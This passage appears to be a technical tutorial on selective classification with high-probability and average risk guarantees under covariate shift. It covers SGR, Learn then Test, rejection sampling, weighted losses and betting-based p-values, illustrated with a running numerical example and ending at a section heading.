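# Selective classifiers with risk guarantees under covariate shift

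## Abstaining classifiers, their guarantees, and what a change of domain breaks

For each input, a selective classifier either returns a prediction or abstains, typically passing the case to a person or to a slower, more expensive model. The idea goes back to work on character recognition in the 1950s, and it suits any task in which a wrong answer is worse than no answer. For example, *SafeGround* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2026) studies models that click on screens on a user's behalf, where one wrong click can approve a payment. Its system carries out the clicks with low measured uncertainty and passes the rest to a stronger model.

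Given enough labeled examples, one can choose a classifier's abstention rule so that the error rate among the inputs it answers very probably stays below a level the user picks. This statistical guarantee holds only for inputs from the same distribution as those examples, so it no longer applies when the classifier moves to a new hospital or a new group of customers. In such settings, unlabeled inputs are often plentiful but labels do not exist yet.

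Reweighting can extend the guarantee to a new domain if only the proportions of different kinds of input have changed, and not how inputs relate to labels. Labeled examples from the old domain can then stand in for the new one, with each example weighted by how common its kind is in the new domain relative to the old. Whether this is useful in practice depends on how many inputs the classifier must decline to keep the guarantee, and on what happens when the weights, which usually have to be estimated, are wrong.

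### Coverage and selective risk

The selective classifiers considered here consist of a fixed model $f$, a confidence score $\kappa$ that assigns each input a number, and a threshold $\theta$. The classifier answers $x$ when $\kappa(x) \ge \theta$ and abstains otherwise. For an image network, the score is commonly the largest output of the final softmax layer, which turns the network's raw outputs into positive numbers that sum to one. For a language model, it may be a confidence expressed in words in the model's output, or how closely repeated answers to the same question agree. The score only has to rank inputs so that higher scores tend to go with correct predictions, and does not have to be a true probability.

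El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, gave the two standard measures of such a classifier. Write $g_\theta(x) = 1$ when it answers and $0$ when it abstains, and let the loss $\ell$ be 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Coverage is the fraction of inputs that the classifier answers, and selective risk is the error rate among them:

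$$\phi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[g_\theta(X)], \qquad R(\theta) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)\, g_\theta(X)]}{\phi(\theta)}.$$

In an invented example, 80% of the questions a question-answering model receives are easy and 20% are hard. If it had to answer everything, it would get 8% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones wrong, or 12.4% overall. At a loose threshold, it answers 90% of the easy questions, with 4% of those answers wrong, and 50% of the hard ones, with 15% wrong. Its coverage is then $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 82\%$. Wrong answers make up 4.38% of all questions, and dividing by the coverage gives a selective risk of 5.3%. At a strict threshold, it answers 70% of the easy questions, with 2% of those answers wrong, and 20% of the hard ones, with 8% wrong. Coverage falls to 60% and selective risk to 2.4%.

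Suppose the user accepts a selective risk of at most 7%, which is the risk level, $\alpha$. Both thresholds meet it, and the user would pick the loose one because it lets the classifier answer more inputs.

Nobody can observe these population figures directly, so the user has to estimate them by counting the model's errors on calibration data, which are labeled examples held back from training. Those counts are noisy. Searching many thresholds for the one that lets the model answer most often while appearing to stay under 7% also favors thresholds that happened to produce few errors on the sample. The user therefore needs a margin for error, and there are two common standards for how that margin should work.

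A high-probability guarantee concerns the threshold that the user actually deploys. If $\hat\theta$ is the threshold that a procedure picks from the calibration sample, the requirement is

$$\Pr\{R(\hat\theta) > \alpha\} \le \delta,$$

where the probability runs over calibration samples. The failure probability $\delta$ is the allowed chance of drawing a sample so unrepresentative that the resulting threshold breaks the risk level. A procedure may also find no threshold that it can certify, and then it certifies nothing. Such a refusal does not count as a failure, though it is of little use to anyone who wanted answers.

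An average guarantee is weaker in that low risk from some calibration samples can offset high risk from others. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) defines the quantity to control as the expected number of accepted errors divided by the expected number of accepted answers, with both expectations taken over calibration samples and test inputs together. Suppose nine calibration samples in ten lead to a threshold with 5% selective risk, and the tenth leads to one with 25%, all at equal coverage. The average is 7%, so an average guarantee at 7% holds. A user who calibrates once and deploys for a year still has a one in ten chance of running at 25%, which a high-probability guarantee at 7% with $\delta = 5\%$ would forbid. The average guarantee may be enough for someone who recalibrates constantly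 and cares about the long-run total.

### From Chow's reject option to SGR

Early theory needed no calibration samples because it assumed that the distributions were known. In Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), the best rule is to reject an input when the probability of its most likely class falls below a cutoff, which depends on the relative penalties for an error and a rejection. El-Yaniv and Wiener dropped the assumption of known distributions and studied which combinations of risk and coverage a learner can reach from a finite sample in a noise-free setting, where some rule in a known class labels every input correctly. In their most demanding case, which allows no errors, the best strategy is to answer only when every rule in the class that fits the training data gives the same label. If the class is finite, the fraction of inputs on which this strategy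 abstains shrinks in proportion to one over the sample size. For linear classifiers, however, they constructed a distribution on which any learner that must never err has to abstain on every input.

Neither approach tells an engineer what to do with a trained neural network. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, supplied a procedure for that case. They argued that costs of the kind Chow used are often hard to state (what is the cost of disengaging an autopilot?), whereas a tolerable error rate is easier to name. Their procedure, selection with guaranteed risk or SGR, takes the network and its confidence score as given and searches for a threshold:

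1. Sort the $m$ calibration examples by confidence score, and set the number of thresholds to try at $k = \lceil \log_2 m \rceil$.
2. Take the score of the example in the middle of the current range as the threshold. At the start the range is the whole sample.
3. Count the $n$ examples at or above the threshold and the $e$ wrong predictions among them, and compute an upper bound $b$ on the selective risk, with failure probability $\delta/k$.
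4. If $b$ is below $\alpha$, continue in the lower-scoring half of the range, where coverage is higher. Otherwise continue in the higher-scoring half.
5. After $k$ rounds, return the last threshold and its bound.

The bound in step 3 is the solution $b$ of

$$\sum_{j=0}^{e} \binom{n}{j} b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \delta/k.$$

The left side is the probability of $e$ or fewer errors in $n$ answers if the true error rate were $b$. Any rate above the solution would give a count this low a probability below $\delta/k$, so the procedure rules it out. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is exact for coin-flip data. It applies here because, at a fixed threshold, the accepted calibration examples are independent draws that are each wrong with probability $R(\theta)$.

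Dividing $\delta$ by $k$ corrects for searching over $k$ thresholds. If each of the $k$ bounds fails with probability at most $\delta/k$, the chance that any of them fails is at most $\delta$. For example, if a rule makes no errors on 100 accepted examples and $\delta = 5\%$, the bound is 3.0% for a single threshold fixed in advance. It rises to 5.4% for a search over 13 thresholds, the number SGR tries with 5,000 calibration examples. For a grid of 101 thresholds it is 7.3%, so a user with $\alpha = 7\%$ would have to reject the rule even though it made no errors on those 100 examples.

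Geifman and El-Yaniv tested SGR on three image benchmarks with $\delta = 0.001$. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their network was 93.5% accurate with no abstention. With the risk level set at 1%, SGR found a threshold with 79% coverage and 0.92% error on held-out images. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, coverage was 60% at a 10% risk level and only 21% at 2%. On the much larger ImageNet collection, where a prediction counted as correct if the true class was among the network's top five, coverage was 59% at a 2% risk level. The held-out error never exceeded the bound in the 38 combinations of task, network and risk level that they reported. The calibration and held-out images were random halves of the same validation set, so the experiments met the assumption of a single distribution.

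The last threshold in SGR's search may not have passed the test in step 4, in which case the returned bound lies above $\alpha$. Someone who wants a strict limit should keep the last threshold that passed, and refuse if none did. The published proof sketch treats each threshold as if it were fixed before the data, but the search picks each threshold after the first according to the errors it counted at the earlier ones. The thresholds it might visit therefore far outnumber the $k$ it does visit, and dividing by $k$ does not obviously cover them. A grid fixed before anyone looks at the calibration data avoids this problem but requires a larger divisor.

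SGR's guarantee does not depend on the quality of the confidence score, but a poor score reduces coverage. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) show how large this reduction can be in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. They applied the exact binomial bound on a fixed grid of 101 thresholds to a language model that states its own confidence. At a 10% risk level, the model could answer 31% of questions from the kind of mathematics benchmark it had trained for. After they added a training stage that taught it to use the whole range of confidence values, it could answer 63%, though its accuracy was about the same.

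### The same recipe in 2026

Nearly a decade later, the procedure has changed little. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies SGR unchanged to identifying molecules from mass spectra, and several methods for language models keep its exact bound but replace its binary search.

Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, use it to decide when to trust a formal proof of a model's answer. A program translates candidate answers into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and their rule accepts a proved answer when three measures of how well the proofs cover the candidates all clear their cutoffs. They first tested 125 combinations of cutoffs, which divided the 5% allowed failure probability into 0.0004 for each combination. With 151 calibration problems and a 15% risk level, no combination was certified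 in any of 20 random partitions of the data. When they instead chose one combination on a separate development sample and tested only that one, at the full 5%, it passed in 12 of the 20 partitions. In both versions, the theorem requires the calibration problems to come from the population on which the system will run.

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, calibrate question answering with semantic entropy, a measure of how widely the meanings of repeated answers scatter. On a commonsense benchmark where LLaMA-3.1-8B gets 27% of questions wrong, the model answered 61% of questions with 9.0% error under their threshold for a 10% risk level. Their theorem divides $\delta$ over a fixed grid, but their algorithm scans every observed score at the undivided $\delta$ and keeps the largest threshold that passes. They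 justify this as fixed-sequence testing, but that method must stop at the first failure, and their algorithm continues past it. The effect may be visible in their results for the weaker Vicuna-13B at a 5% risk level, where only 14 of 100 random splits produced a threshold and the average test error in those 14 was 5.5%. Noise in the test halves could account for part of the excess, but an excess is also expected when an uncorrected search passes mainly on lucky samples. *Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification* (2026) also scans thresholds with uncorrected bounds, and explicitly claims no guarantee for the result.

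Even a faultless correction for the search leaves all of these methods tied to the distribution behind the calibration data.

### Covariate shift and the density ratio

Call the distribution that supplied the labeled calibration data the source, and the one on which the classifier runs the target. Without some link between them, source labels carry no information about target errors. The usual link is covariate shift, which Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, trace to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. The inputs have different distributions in source and target, but the distribution of the label given the input is the same:

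$$p_{\text{source}}(x) \ne p_{\text{target}}(x), \qquad p_{\text{source}}(y \mid x) = p_{\text{target}}(y \mid x).$$

Under covariate shift, a fixed model has the same chance of being wrong on a given input in both the source and target domains. This is a strong assumption that unlabeled target data cannot confirm, and it fails in the tests on real domain changes described later.

In the example, suppose the source is the mix of 80% easy and 20% hard questions, and the target is 40% easy and 60% hard. Only the mix changes between them. Questions of each type are as difficult as before, and the model still answers or abstains on each question as it did.

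The density ratio, also called the importance weight, records how far it has moved at each input:

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)}{p_{\text{source}}(x)}.$$

Here $w$ is $0.4/0.8 = 0.5$ for easy questions and $0.6/0.2 = 3$ for hard ones. The ratio bound $B$, which $w$ never exceeds, is 3. The ratios always average to one when weighted by the source proportions, and here $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 3 = 1$.

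The ratio makes sense only if every kind of input that occurs in the target also has some chance of occurring in the source. If a tenth of the target questions were in a language absent from the source, no weighting of source examples could reveal the error rate on them. Source inputs that never occur in the target are harmless because they get weight zero. A finite $B$ ensures that the source covers the target, and it also limits how much of the source can have weight zero. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) notes that the ratio must be positive on at least a fraction $1/B$ of the source, since otherwise the weights could not average to one.

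With these conditions in place, any average over the target equals a weighted average over the source. For a quantity $h(x,y)$, such as the indicator of a wrong answer,

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[w(X)\,h(X,Y)]
&= \int \frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)}{p_{\text{source}}(x)}\, h(x,y)\, p_{\text{source}}(x)\, p(y \mid x)\, dx\, dy \\
&= \int h(x,y)\, p_{\text{target}}(x)\, p(y \mid x)\, dx\, dy \\
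&= \mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[h(X,Y)].
\end{aligned}$$

The source density cancels in the second line. Covariate shift does its work in the third, where $p(y \mid x)$ has to be the target's conditional distribution as well as the source's. Selective risk is a ratio of two averages, so the identity applies once above the line and once below:

$$R_{\text{target}}(\theta) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[w(X)\,\ell(f(X),Y)\,g_\theta(X)]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[w(X)\,g_\theta(X)]}.$$

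The denominator is the target coverage, which involves no labels, so one can estimate it directly as the fraction of unlabeled target inputs that score above the threshold. Only the numerator requires labels, and therefore weights.

At the loose threshold, wrong answers to easy questions make up 2.88% of the source, and wrong answers to hard questions make up 1.5%. Weighting these by 0.5 and 3 gives 1.44% and 4.5% of the target, or 5.94% in total. The same weights reduce coverage from 82% on the source to $0.5 \times 72\% + 3 \times 10\% = 66\%$ on the target. The selective risk on the target is therefore $5.94/66 = 9.0\%$, two percentage points above the user's limit.

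| Rule | Source coverage | Source selective risk | Target coverage | Target selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 100% | 12.4% | 100% | 21.2% |
| Loose threshold | 82% | 5.3% | 66% | 9.0% |
| Strict threshold | 60% | 2.4% | 40% | 3.8% |

Given these two thresholds and a large source sample, an unweighted procedure would certify the loose one, which does meet the 7% level on the source. More source data would only narrow the estimate around 5.3%, which is the risk on the source, not the target. Only the strict threshold meets the 7% level on the target, and with it the classifier answers 40% of the questions there.

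The identity holds for exact averages, but a calibration sample is finite. Among 1,000 source examples, the model at the loose threshold would answer about 820 and get about 44 wrong, 15 of them hard questions. After weighting, those 15 errors account for 76% of the estimated target error, so a few more or fewer would change the estimate substantially. The exact binomial bound also no longer applies, because it counts every error as one, whereas errors now have weights of 0.5 or 3. A high-probability guarantee on the target needs tests designed for weighted losses.

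## High-probability guarantees when the density ratios are known

A user sometimes knows the density ratios exactly. For instance, a company might label a sample of its own questions that deliberately overrepresents easy ones, and know the proportions of easy and hard questions in both the sample and the full collection. With exact ratios and a correct ratio bound $B$, two constructions give a high-probability guarantee on the target. One discards source examples at random so that the rest are distributed like target data. The other keeps every example and weights its loss, which requires rewriting selective risk as a single average. Both constructions test many thresholds without dividing $\delta$ among them.

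### Turning a ratio into an average

Selective risk is hard to bound from weighted examples because it is a ratio of two unknown quantities that both change with the threshold. A user could bound the wrong answers from above and the coverage from below, then divide, but this requires splitting $\delta$ between the two bounds and allowing for both estimates to be off in the unfavorable direction at once. Selective risk can also rise as the threshold becomes stricter. If 6 of 100 answers are wrong and a stricter threshold removes 20 correct answers, the error rate rises from 6% to 7.5%.

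The division goes away because the user has fixed $\alpha$ in advance. Write $S$ for $g_\theta(X)$, which is 1 on answered inputs and 0 otherwise, and $L$ for the loss $\ell(f(X),Y)$. As long as target coverage is positive,

$$\begin{aligned}
R_{\text{target}}(\theta) \le \alpha
&\iff \mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[S L] \le \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[S] \\
&\iff \mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[S(L-\alpha)] \le 0 \\
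&\iff \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[w(X)\,S(L-\alpha)] \le 0.
\end{aligned}$$

*LEC* (Wang, Aniri and colleagues, 2025) builds a calibration method on the unweighted version, and *Certify or Refuse* uses the weighted one. The condition on coverage is needed because a classifier that answers nothing has an average of zero and so also satisfies the inequality. *Certify or Refuse* rules this case out by setting the selective risk of such a classifier to infinity.

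In the linear form, a wrong answer adds $1-\alpha$, a correct answer subtracts $\alpha$, and an abstention adds nothing. At a 7% risk level, it takes a little over 13 correct answers to offset one wrong one. The weights then scale these amounts. In the running example, a wrong answer to a hard question adds $3 \times 0.93 = 2.79$ and a correct answer to an easy question subtracts $0.5 \times 0.07 = 0.035$, so it takes about 80 correct easy answers to offset one wrong hard one. The average over the source is $+0.0132$ at the loose threshold and $-0.0128$ at the strict one, so only the strict threshold meets the risk limit on the target.

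This rewriting does not make the risk monotone. Lin and Dong (2026) point out in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* that a stricter threshold raises the total when it removes a correct answer and lowers it when it removes a wrong one. They note that the standard finite-sample theorem of conformal risk control, a family of methods with average guarantees, does not apply here because it requires a loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold changes.

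### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, proposed a framework that works whatever the shape of the risk curve. It treats each threshold as a hypothesis to test. For selective risk, the version that suits an ordered list of thresholds runs as follows:

1. Before looking at the calibration data, fix a list of thresholds $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_N$, ordered from strict to loose.
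2. For each threshold, take as the null hypothesis that it is unsafe, meaning $R(\theta_j) > \alpha$. Compute a p-value $p_j$ from the calibration data. This is a number that, if the null hypothesis is true, falls at or below any level $u$ with probability at most $u$.
3. Go through the list in order. Certify $\theta_j$ if $p_j \le \delta$ and move to the next threshold. Stop at the first one with $p_j > \delta$.
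4. Deploy one of the certified thresholds, normally the loosest, or refuse if there are none.

Every test uses the full $\delta$, which looks too generous for a search over many thresholds. To see why it is enough, let $\theta_{j^*}$ be the first threshold on the list that is truly unsafe. Its position depends on the distribution and on the list, but not on the calibration sample. The procedure can reach a later threshold only by certifying $\theta_{j^*}$ on the way, so it cannot certify any unsafe threshold without certifying this one. Therefore

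$$\Pr\{\text{some certified threshold is unsafe}\} \le \Pr\{p_{j^*} \le \delta\} \le \delta.$$

The procedure can certify an unsafe threshold only if it wrongly certifies the first unsafe one in the list, so each test can use the full $\delta$. The p-values may be heavily dependent because they all come from the same sample, but the argument doesn't require independence. It doesn't require a monotone risk either. If a temporary rise in risk early in the list makes a test fail, the procedure stops there and misses any looser thresholds that are safe, which lowers coverage but doesn't affect the guarantee. Because the guarantee covers all certified thresholds at once, the user may choose among them by any criterion, even one measured on the same data.

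Fixed-order testing can give a much lower risk bound than dividing $\delta$ among the thresholds. For a rule with no errors on 100 accepted examples, the upper bound is 7.3% when $\delta$ is shared among 101 thresholds and 3.0% under fixed-order testing, provided that every earlier threshold passed. Angelopoulos and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation with 1,000 candidate settings and 5,000 data points. At a 15% risk level, fixed-order testing certified some settings, while dividing $\delta$ equally certified none. At 20%, both approaches certified settings up to the same point.

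The guarantee fails if the user orders the list after seeing the calibration labels, or continues past a failure, as Dong and Shinnou's algorithm does. Starting with a very strict threshold is also a problem, because it leaves too few answers to pass the test. At $\alpha = 7\%$ and $\delta = 5\%$, a threshold with no errors passes only if it accepts at least 42 examples, since $0.93^{42}$ is just under 0.05. If the first threshold accepts only 20, the procedure stops at once. Angelopoulos and colleagues left out thresholds with fewer than 25 answers when they applied the method to selective classification on ImageNet. Under covariate shift, the user can choose the starting point using the unlabeled target inputs, which are independent of the calibration sample and show what fraction of inputs each threshold would accept. A user who cannot tell where the safe region begins can also start at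 several points and split $\delta$ among them.

On unshifted data, the p-value for selective risk is the exact binomial probability used to derive the Clopper–Pearson bound, so $p_j \le \delta$ if and only if that bound is at most $\alpha$. Covariate shift changes only how to compute a valid p-value.

### Rejection sampling

Park, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift*, turn source data into target data. (PAC, for "probably approximately correct", is another name for a high-probability guarantee.) For each labeled source example, their method draws a random number $V$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and keeps the example if $V \le w(x)/B$. An example with the largest possible ratio always stays, and one with a ratio of zero never does. Overall, the chance of keeping an example is $\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[w(X)]/B = 1/B$, because the ratios average to one. The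 density of the kept inputs is therefore

$$\frac{p_{\text{source}}(x)\; w(x)/B}{1/B} = p_{\text{source}}(x)\,w(x) = p_{\text{target}}(x).$$

Whether an example is kept depends only on its input and a random number, so its label still follows $p(y \mid x)$, which is the same in both domains under covariate shift. The kept examples are therefore independent labeled draws from the target. Errors among them are counted without weights, so the exact binomial bound applies.

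Park and colleagues designed this method for prediction sets, which are lists of labels meant to include the true one. In that setting, an error is a set that omits the true label, and every kept example is a trial. Loosening the threshold enlarges the sets and can only reduce omissions, so a simple search along the thresholds is safe.

Selective risk requires two changes. First, the trials are only the kept examples that the classifier answers. If it answers $n$ of them at threshold $\theta$, the number of errors follows a binomial distribution with $n$ trials and error probability $R_{\text{target}}(\theta)$. With $e$ errors observed, the p-value is the binomial probability of $e$ or fewer errors in $n$ answers at an error rate of exactly $\alpha$. This p-value is valid for every $n$, so it remains valid when $n$ is random. Second, the search uses fixed-order testing, because selective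 risk can rise and fall along the list of thresholds.

### Certifying the strict threshold

Suppose the user has 2,000 labeled source questions, 1,600 easy and 400 hard, and sets $\alpha = 7\%$ and $\delta = 5\%$. With $B = 3$, rejection sampling keeps every hard question and each easy one with probability 1/6. This typically leaves about 667 questions, 267 easy and 400 hard, matching the target's 40:60 mix. With the strict threshold, the classifier answers 70% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones, about 267 questions in total. About 10 of these answers are wrong, about six of them on hard questions.

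For 10 errors in 267 answers, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound is 6.3% and the p-value is 1.8%. The strict threshold passes, so the procedure moves on to the loose one, where the classifier answers about 440 of the kept questions and gets about 40 wrong. This 9% error rate is already above the limit, so the procedure stops. The user deploys the strict threshold, with a selective risk certified to be at most 7% and a target coverage of 40%.

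With only 1,000 labels, rejection sampling leaves 333 questions, of which the classifier answers 133 and gets 5 wrong. The observed error rate is about the same as before, but the upper bound is now 7.7%. The strict threshold therefore fails and the procedure does not certify a classifier, although the true selective risk is 3.8%, well within the limit.

| Source labels | Kept | Answered | Wrong | Upper bound | Outcome at 7% |
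|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 667 | 267 | 10 | 6.3% | Certified |
| 1,000 | 333 | 133 | 5 | 7.7% | Refused |

These are typical counts, and actual samples vary. With 267 answers, the strict threshold passes with up to 11 errors and fails with 12. If the numbers of answers and errors both vary by chance, about 70% of samples of 2,000 labels would lead to certification, and about 40% of samples of 1,000. A user who wants to be fairly sure of getting a usable threshold therefore needs more labels than a calculation based on typical counts would give.

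Rejection sampling uses random numbers, so two users with the same labeled data can reach different results. This variation is also covered by $\delta$, as long as each user draws the numbers once. The guarantee no longer holds if a user keeps redrawing them until the threshold passes.

A cruder method, which Park and colleagues used as a comparison, avoids discarding data. Since no ratio exceeds $B$, errors can be at most $B$ times as common in the target as in the source. In the example, wrong answers at the strict threshold make up 1.44% of the source, so they make up at most 4.32% of the target. Dividing by the target coverage of 40% gives a selective risk of up to 10.8%. The user could never certify the strict threshold with this bound, however many labels they collected, because it counts every error at the largest ratio.

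### Weighting the losses instead

Rejection sampling discards two-thirds of the labels in the example, and a larger $B$ would discard more. In *High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift*, Almeida, Bravo and colleagues (2025) keep all the source data and weight the loss by the density ratios. For an ordinary risk, which averages over all inputs, the weighted source average equals the target average, so a valid p-value for the first is directly valid for the second.

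Selective risk averages only over answered inputs, and their Theorem 9 deals with conditional risks of this kind. They illustrate it with quantities such as the false positive rate, but *Certify or Refuse* observes that selective risk is the case where the condition is "the classifier answers". The theorem replaces the loss by

$$L' = w(X)\,\bigl(L\,S + \alpha\,(1-S)\bigr).$$

An answered input counts with its actual loss, and an input on which the classifier abstains counts as if it had a loss of exactly $\alpha$. Abstentions then pull the average neither above the limit nor below it. In symbols,

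$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[L'] > \alpha
&\iff \mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[L S] + \alpha\,\bigl(1 - \mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[S]\bigr) > \alpha \\
&\iff \mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[L S] > \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[S] \\
&\iff R_{\text{target}}(\theta) > \alpha.
\end{aligned}$$

Testing whether the plain source average of $L'$ exceeds $\alpha$ therefore also tests whether the threshold is unsafe on the target, so the user can run Learn then Test as before.

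The transformed loss and the linear form carry the same information on average. The mean of $L'$ is exactly $\alpha$ higher than the mean of $wS(L-\alpha)$, because the ratios average to one. Example by example they differ, since the linear form ignores abstentions and the transformed loss charges $\alpha w$ for each. At the strict threshold, the six possible outcomes are:

| Outcome | Share of source | Linear form $wS(L-\alpha)$ | Transformed loss $L'$ |
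|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, correct answer | 54.88% | −0.035 | 0 |
| Easy, wrong answer | 1.12% | 0.465 | 0.5 |
| Easy, abstention | 24.00% | 0 | 0.035 |
| Hard, correct answer | 3.68% | −0.21 | 0 |
| Hard, wrong answer | 0.32% | 2.79 | 3 |
| Hard, abstention | 16.00% | 0 | 0.21 |
| **Average** | | **−0.0128** | **0.0572** |

Both versions have a range of width $B$, from 0 to 3 for the transformed loss and from −0.21 to 2.79 for the linear form. The linear form has a slightly lower variance here, 0.029 compared with 0.036.

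The table also shows that testing is difficult because the average loss of 0.0572 is only 0.0128 below the limit of 0.07, while about one example in 300 has a loss of 3. The exact binomial bound does not apply to weighted losses, so the p-value has to come from a general inequality for bounded variables. The number of labels the method needs depends heavily on which inequality the user picks.

### Three p-values for weighted losses

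Almeida and colleagues compared three p-values, each computed after dividing the losses by $B$ so that they lie between 0 and 1.

The Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value, which Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend for general bounded losses, uses only the sample mean. It must therefore be valid even for the most variable distribution with a given mean, in which every loss is either 0 or $B$. In the example, such a distribution with a mean of 0.07 would have a variance of 0.205, nearly six times the actual variance of the transformed loss, so the p-value is conservative.

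Empirical Bernstein inequalities estimate the variance from the data. The version that Almeida and colleagues test certifies a threshold if

$$\bar{L}' + \hat\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7B\log(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)} \le \alpha,$$

where $\bar L'$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $n$ transformed losses. The middle term adapts to the data, while the last one is a fixed charge for the range, which protects against large losses that the sample happened to miss. With 2,000 labels and $B = 3$, this charge alone is 0.0129, slightly more than the whole gap between the strict threshold's average and the limit. The test would typically refuse even if the losses hardly varied at all.

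The third p-value comes from *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020). Almeida and colleagues adopt this p-value, and it was the least conservative of the three in their fraud-detection simulations.

### The p-value as a gambler's capital

Imagine a gambler who believes that a threshold is safe and bets against the null hypothesis that it is not. The gambler starts with a capital of 1 and goes through the calibration examples one at a time. Before seeing example $i$, the gambler chooses a stake $\nu_i$ between 0 and 1, using only the earlier examples. After example $i$, the capital is

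$$K_i = K_{i-1}\left(1 + \nu_i\,\frac{\alpha - L'_i}{B}\right).$$

The gambler's capital grows when the loss is below $\alpha$ and shrinks when it is above. In the example, with a stake of 0.7, each correct answer multiplies the capital by 1.016. A wrong answer multiplies it by 0.90 if the question is easy and by 0.32 if it is hard, so it takes about 70 correct answers to recover from one wrong answer to a hard question.

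If the threshold is unsafe, the average loss is above $\alpha$, and every bet loses money on average, whatever the stakes. The gambler may still get lucky, but Ville's inequality limits how often. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching a capital of $1/\delta$. The expected capital never exceeds the initial 1, and it is at least $1/\delta$ times the probability of reaching that target, so this probability is at most $\delta$. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), Ville called the result the theorem of gamblers' ruin, because someone who starts with one unit and tries to bankrupt the casino will rarely succeed.

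For $\delta = 5\%$, the user certifies the threshold if the capital ever reaches 20. The p-value is one divided by the highest capital along the way:

$$p = \frac{1}{\max_{i \le n} K_i}.$$

The validity of this p-value does not depend on good stakes, but its usefulness does. If the stakes are too small, the capital grows slowly even when the threshold is safe. If they are too large, a single costly error wipes out most of the gains. Almeida and colleagues use the rule

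$$\nu_i = \min\left\{1,\; \sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{n\,\hat\sigma_{i-1}^2}}\right\},$$

where $\hat\sigma_{i-1}^2$ is a running estimate of the variance of the rescaled losses before example $i$. The gambler bets boldly while the losses vary little and more cautiously when they vary a lot. In this way the p-value takes advantage of low variance without a separate charge like the last term of the Bernstein test.

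Ville's inequality covers the whole path of the capital, so the user can also label examples one at a time and stop as soon as the capital reaches 20. The exact binomial test does not allow this, because recomputing it after every new label and stopping the first time it passes would give an unsafe threshold many chances to be accepted by chance.

The order of the examples matters. If the source data are sorted by type and the easy types come first, the capital may reach 20 before the difficult types appear. Randomly shuffling the data once beforehand solves this. Almeida and colleagues suggest averaging the capital over several shuffles so that the result depends less on any one of them. But Waudby-Smith and Ramdas show only that such an average is valid for the capital at the end of the data, and warn that the argument based on the whole path no longer holds. A user who averages should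 therefore use the final capital, not its maximum.

### Which construction needs fewer labels

The running example allows a direct comparison. Take a source sample whose proportions match the population, and ask how large it must be before the strict threshold passes at $\alpha = 7\%$ and $\delta = 5\%$:

| Construction | Source labels needed, roughly |
|---|---|
| Rejection sampling, exact binomial | 1,400 |
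| Weighted losses, betting | 2,600 |
| Weighted losses, empirical Bernstein | 4,800 |
| Weighted losses, Hoeffding–Bentkus | 5,500 |

Among the three weighted tests, betting needs about half as many labels as the others. Rejection sampling needs even fewer, although it discards two-thirds of the data. Its exact binomial test loses almost nothing to approximation, whereas the weighted tests have to hold for every distribution on the same range. Because $B$ is only 3, this precision more than makes up for the discarded examples.

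Weighting can also be less conservative than rejection sampling. Rejection sampling keeps only a fraction $1/B$ of the source even if the largest ratio belongs to a tiny group of inputs, while weighting keeps the ordinary examples too. Almeida and colleagues generally found weighting less conservative in their experiments, but they acknowledge that rejection sampling may do better in individual cases, and they leave choosing between the two automatically to future work. Running both at level $\delta$ and deploying whichever certifies more would double the bound on the failure probability, so a user has to choose in advance or give each method half of $\delta$.

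Better stakes would narrow the gap in the example. The published rule sets stakes from the variance alone, which makes them too high when the variance comes from rare, very large losses. With 2,000 labels, it typically leaves the gambler with a capital of about 4, whereas a constant stake of 0.56 would bring it to about 18, just short of the required 20. With the linear form, which varies less, the best constant stake would bring it to about 26. Nobody knows the best stake beforehand, but these figures suggest that much of the gap comes from the betting rule rather than from weighting itself. *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (2026) derives stakes for a fixed sample size, intended to match the efficiency of a normal approximation.

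The normal approximation's guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples, and with weighted losses the sample must contain many heavily weighted errors for the approximation to be accurate. The method needs no ratio bound and far fewer labels, and would pass the strict threshold with about 590. But a sample of that size contains on average only two wrong answers to hard questions, and about one sample in seven contains none. When there are none, the estimated risk and its estimated variance are both far too low.

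## Conformal guarantees that hold on average

In the running example, the most label-efficient high-probability test needed about 1,400 labels to certify the strict threshold. Conformal methods can often work with fewer labels because their guarantee holds only on average. They were first developed to build prediction sets, and extending them to selective risk takes care because the standard proof relies on a property that selective risk lacks.

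### Weighted conformal prediction

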